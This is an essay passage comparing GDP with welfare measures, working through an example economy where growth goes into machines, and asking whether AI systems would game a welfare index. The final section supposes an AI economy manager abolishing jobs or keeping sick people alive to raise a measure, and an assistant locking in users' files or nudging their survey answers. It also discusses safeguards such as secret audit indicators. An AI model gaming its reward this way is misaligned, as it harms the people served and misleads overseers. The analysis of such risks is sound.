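Supporters of growth can point to Jones and Klenow's own results. Across the 13 countries they studied in detail, GDP per person and welfare had a correlation of 0.98. Differences like France's are common but small next to the gap between Malawi and the United States, whose incomes differ by a factor of more than 70. Welfare also grew faster than income between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, at 3.1% a year compared with 2.1%, mostly because people were living longer. This growth is hard to reconcile with Philipsen's claim that measures of well-being have started to decline "across the board."

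About 800 million people still live on less than $3 a day. Dividing the world's output equally would give everyone less than a third of what the average American produces, so redistribution alone can't make everyone as rich as people in rich countries are now. O'Neill and colleagues criticize growth mainly in wealthy countries, but medicines and cheaper solar panels often come from those countries and help people elsewhere. Growth also lets people choose more leisure, as Keynes hoped.

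GDP also has practical advantages. Statisticians can estimate it every quarter by broadly the same rules in every country, and governments need it to judge how much tax they can raise and how much debt they can afford. If governments replaced it with an index of many goals, they could always point to some component that had improved.

O'Neill and colleagues claim that extra income matters little once people have met their needs. This is also doubtful, given the evidence that happiness keeps rising with income for most people. However, the case for growth rests on economies where most of the output, or the income from it, reached people sooner or later. The correlation of 0.98 is good evidence about those economies, but we can't infer from it what would happen in one where machines bought most of the output.

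### One economy, several measures

Suppose an economy has a GDP of $100, of which people consume $80 and firms invest $20. Its machines are worth $150 and lose a tenth of their value every year. Over ten years GDP doubles, but all of the growth goes into new machines. Population, consumption, leisure and life expectancy stay the same, as does the $10 surplus people get from free services. Energy use doubles.

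| Measure | At the start | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | $100 | $200 |
| Net product | $85 | $151 |
| Machines at market prices | $150 | $493 |
| GDP plus surplus from free services | $110 | $210 |
| Consumption-equivalent welfare | 100 | 100 |
| Life satisfaction, out of 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Consumption as a share of GDP | 80% | 40% |
| Energy use | 100 | 200 |

A government looking at the first four measures would see no reason to worry. Net product grows less than GDP because more machines wear out, but it still rises by 77%. Adding the surplus from free services to GDP captures value that GDP omits, but the total still includes investment, so it nearly doubles too.

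Consumption-equivalent welfare doesn't fall, so officials would be alarmed only if they compared it with GDP and saw output double while people gained nothing. The survey is a weaker warning because answers can stay flat even while consumption grows, as they have in the United States. Under the Doughnut, energy use above the cap would trigger a warning, but it would do so even if the energy were running hospitals.

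The share of GDP that people consume gives the earliest and clearest signal. It would be down to 65% after three years. But a low share can also have a harmless cause, such as a poorer country investing heavily to catch up.

None of these measures shows whether the machines will ever serve people. Suppose people own the machines and decide after ten years to replace only those that wear out. They could then consume $151 a year, nearly twice as much as before, and the ten years would look like sensible saving. If companies without human owners hold the machines, people may never get anything from them. Every number in the table is the same in both cases, so a government would also need to track the human ownership share. Ruan's accounts might show the difference because they record who has claims on AI capital.

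### Would AI systems game a welfare index?

An accurate index can become unreliable once someone is rewarded for raising it, as Binhai's GDP did. AI systems could put far more effort into raising an index than local officials could.

An AI system that manages an economy and is rewarded for raising Jones and Klenow's measure could do so by abolishing everyone's job, because the measure treats all time without work as leisure. Based on their figures for the United States, ending all paid work would raise measured welfare by roughly 40% to 50% if consumption stayed the same. People's consumption could then fall by about 30% without lowering the measure, even if many of them missed their jobs. The measure also leaves out illness, so the system would gain more by keeping sick people alive than by making them well.

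Choice experiments have a different weakness. If an AI assistant stores all of Ann's files and makes them hard to move, she might ask for $300 instead of $100 to give it up for a month. Her measured surplus would triple because leaving had become harder. An assistant that let her forget how to do her own work would have the same effect. Since a question about politics can change people's survey answers, an assistant that talks to them every day and has access to the interview schedule surely could too.

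Ruan expects flourishing indexes to be gamed and argues that none should be an AI model's only reward. Ruan's proposed safeguards include fixed limits that no gain can override, indicators that change over time, independent audits, and people's own accounts of their lives. Using several indicators helps. For example, if the system abolished all jobs, the consumption-equivalent measure would rise, but surveys would probably show that many people felt useless.

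Auditors could also keep some indicators secret and use them to check the ones that are rewarded. Suppose a company earns a bonus when its assistant's users become more satisfied with their lives, and average satisfaction rises from 7 to 8. If the users are also sleeping better, seeing friends more often and missing less work through illness, the improvement is probably real. If only their reported satisfaction has changed, the auditors should find out what the assistant has been telling users. This works only while the assistant can't find out or guess which indicators the auditors will check.
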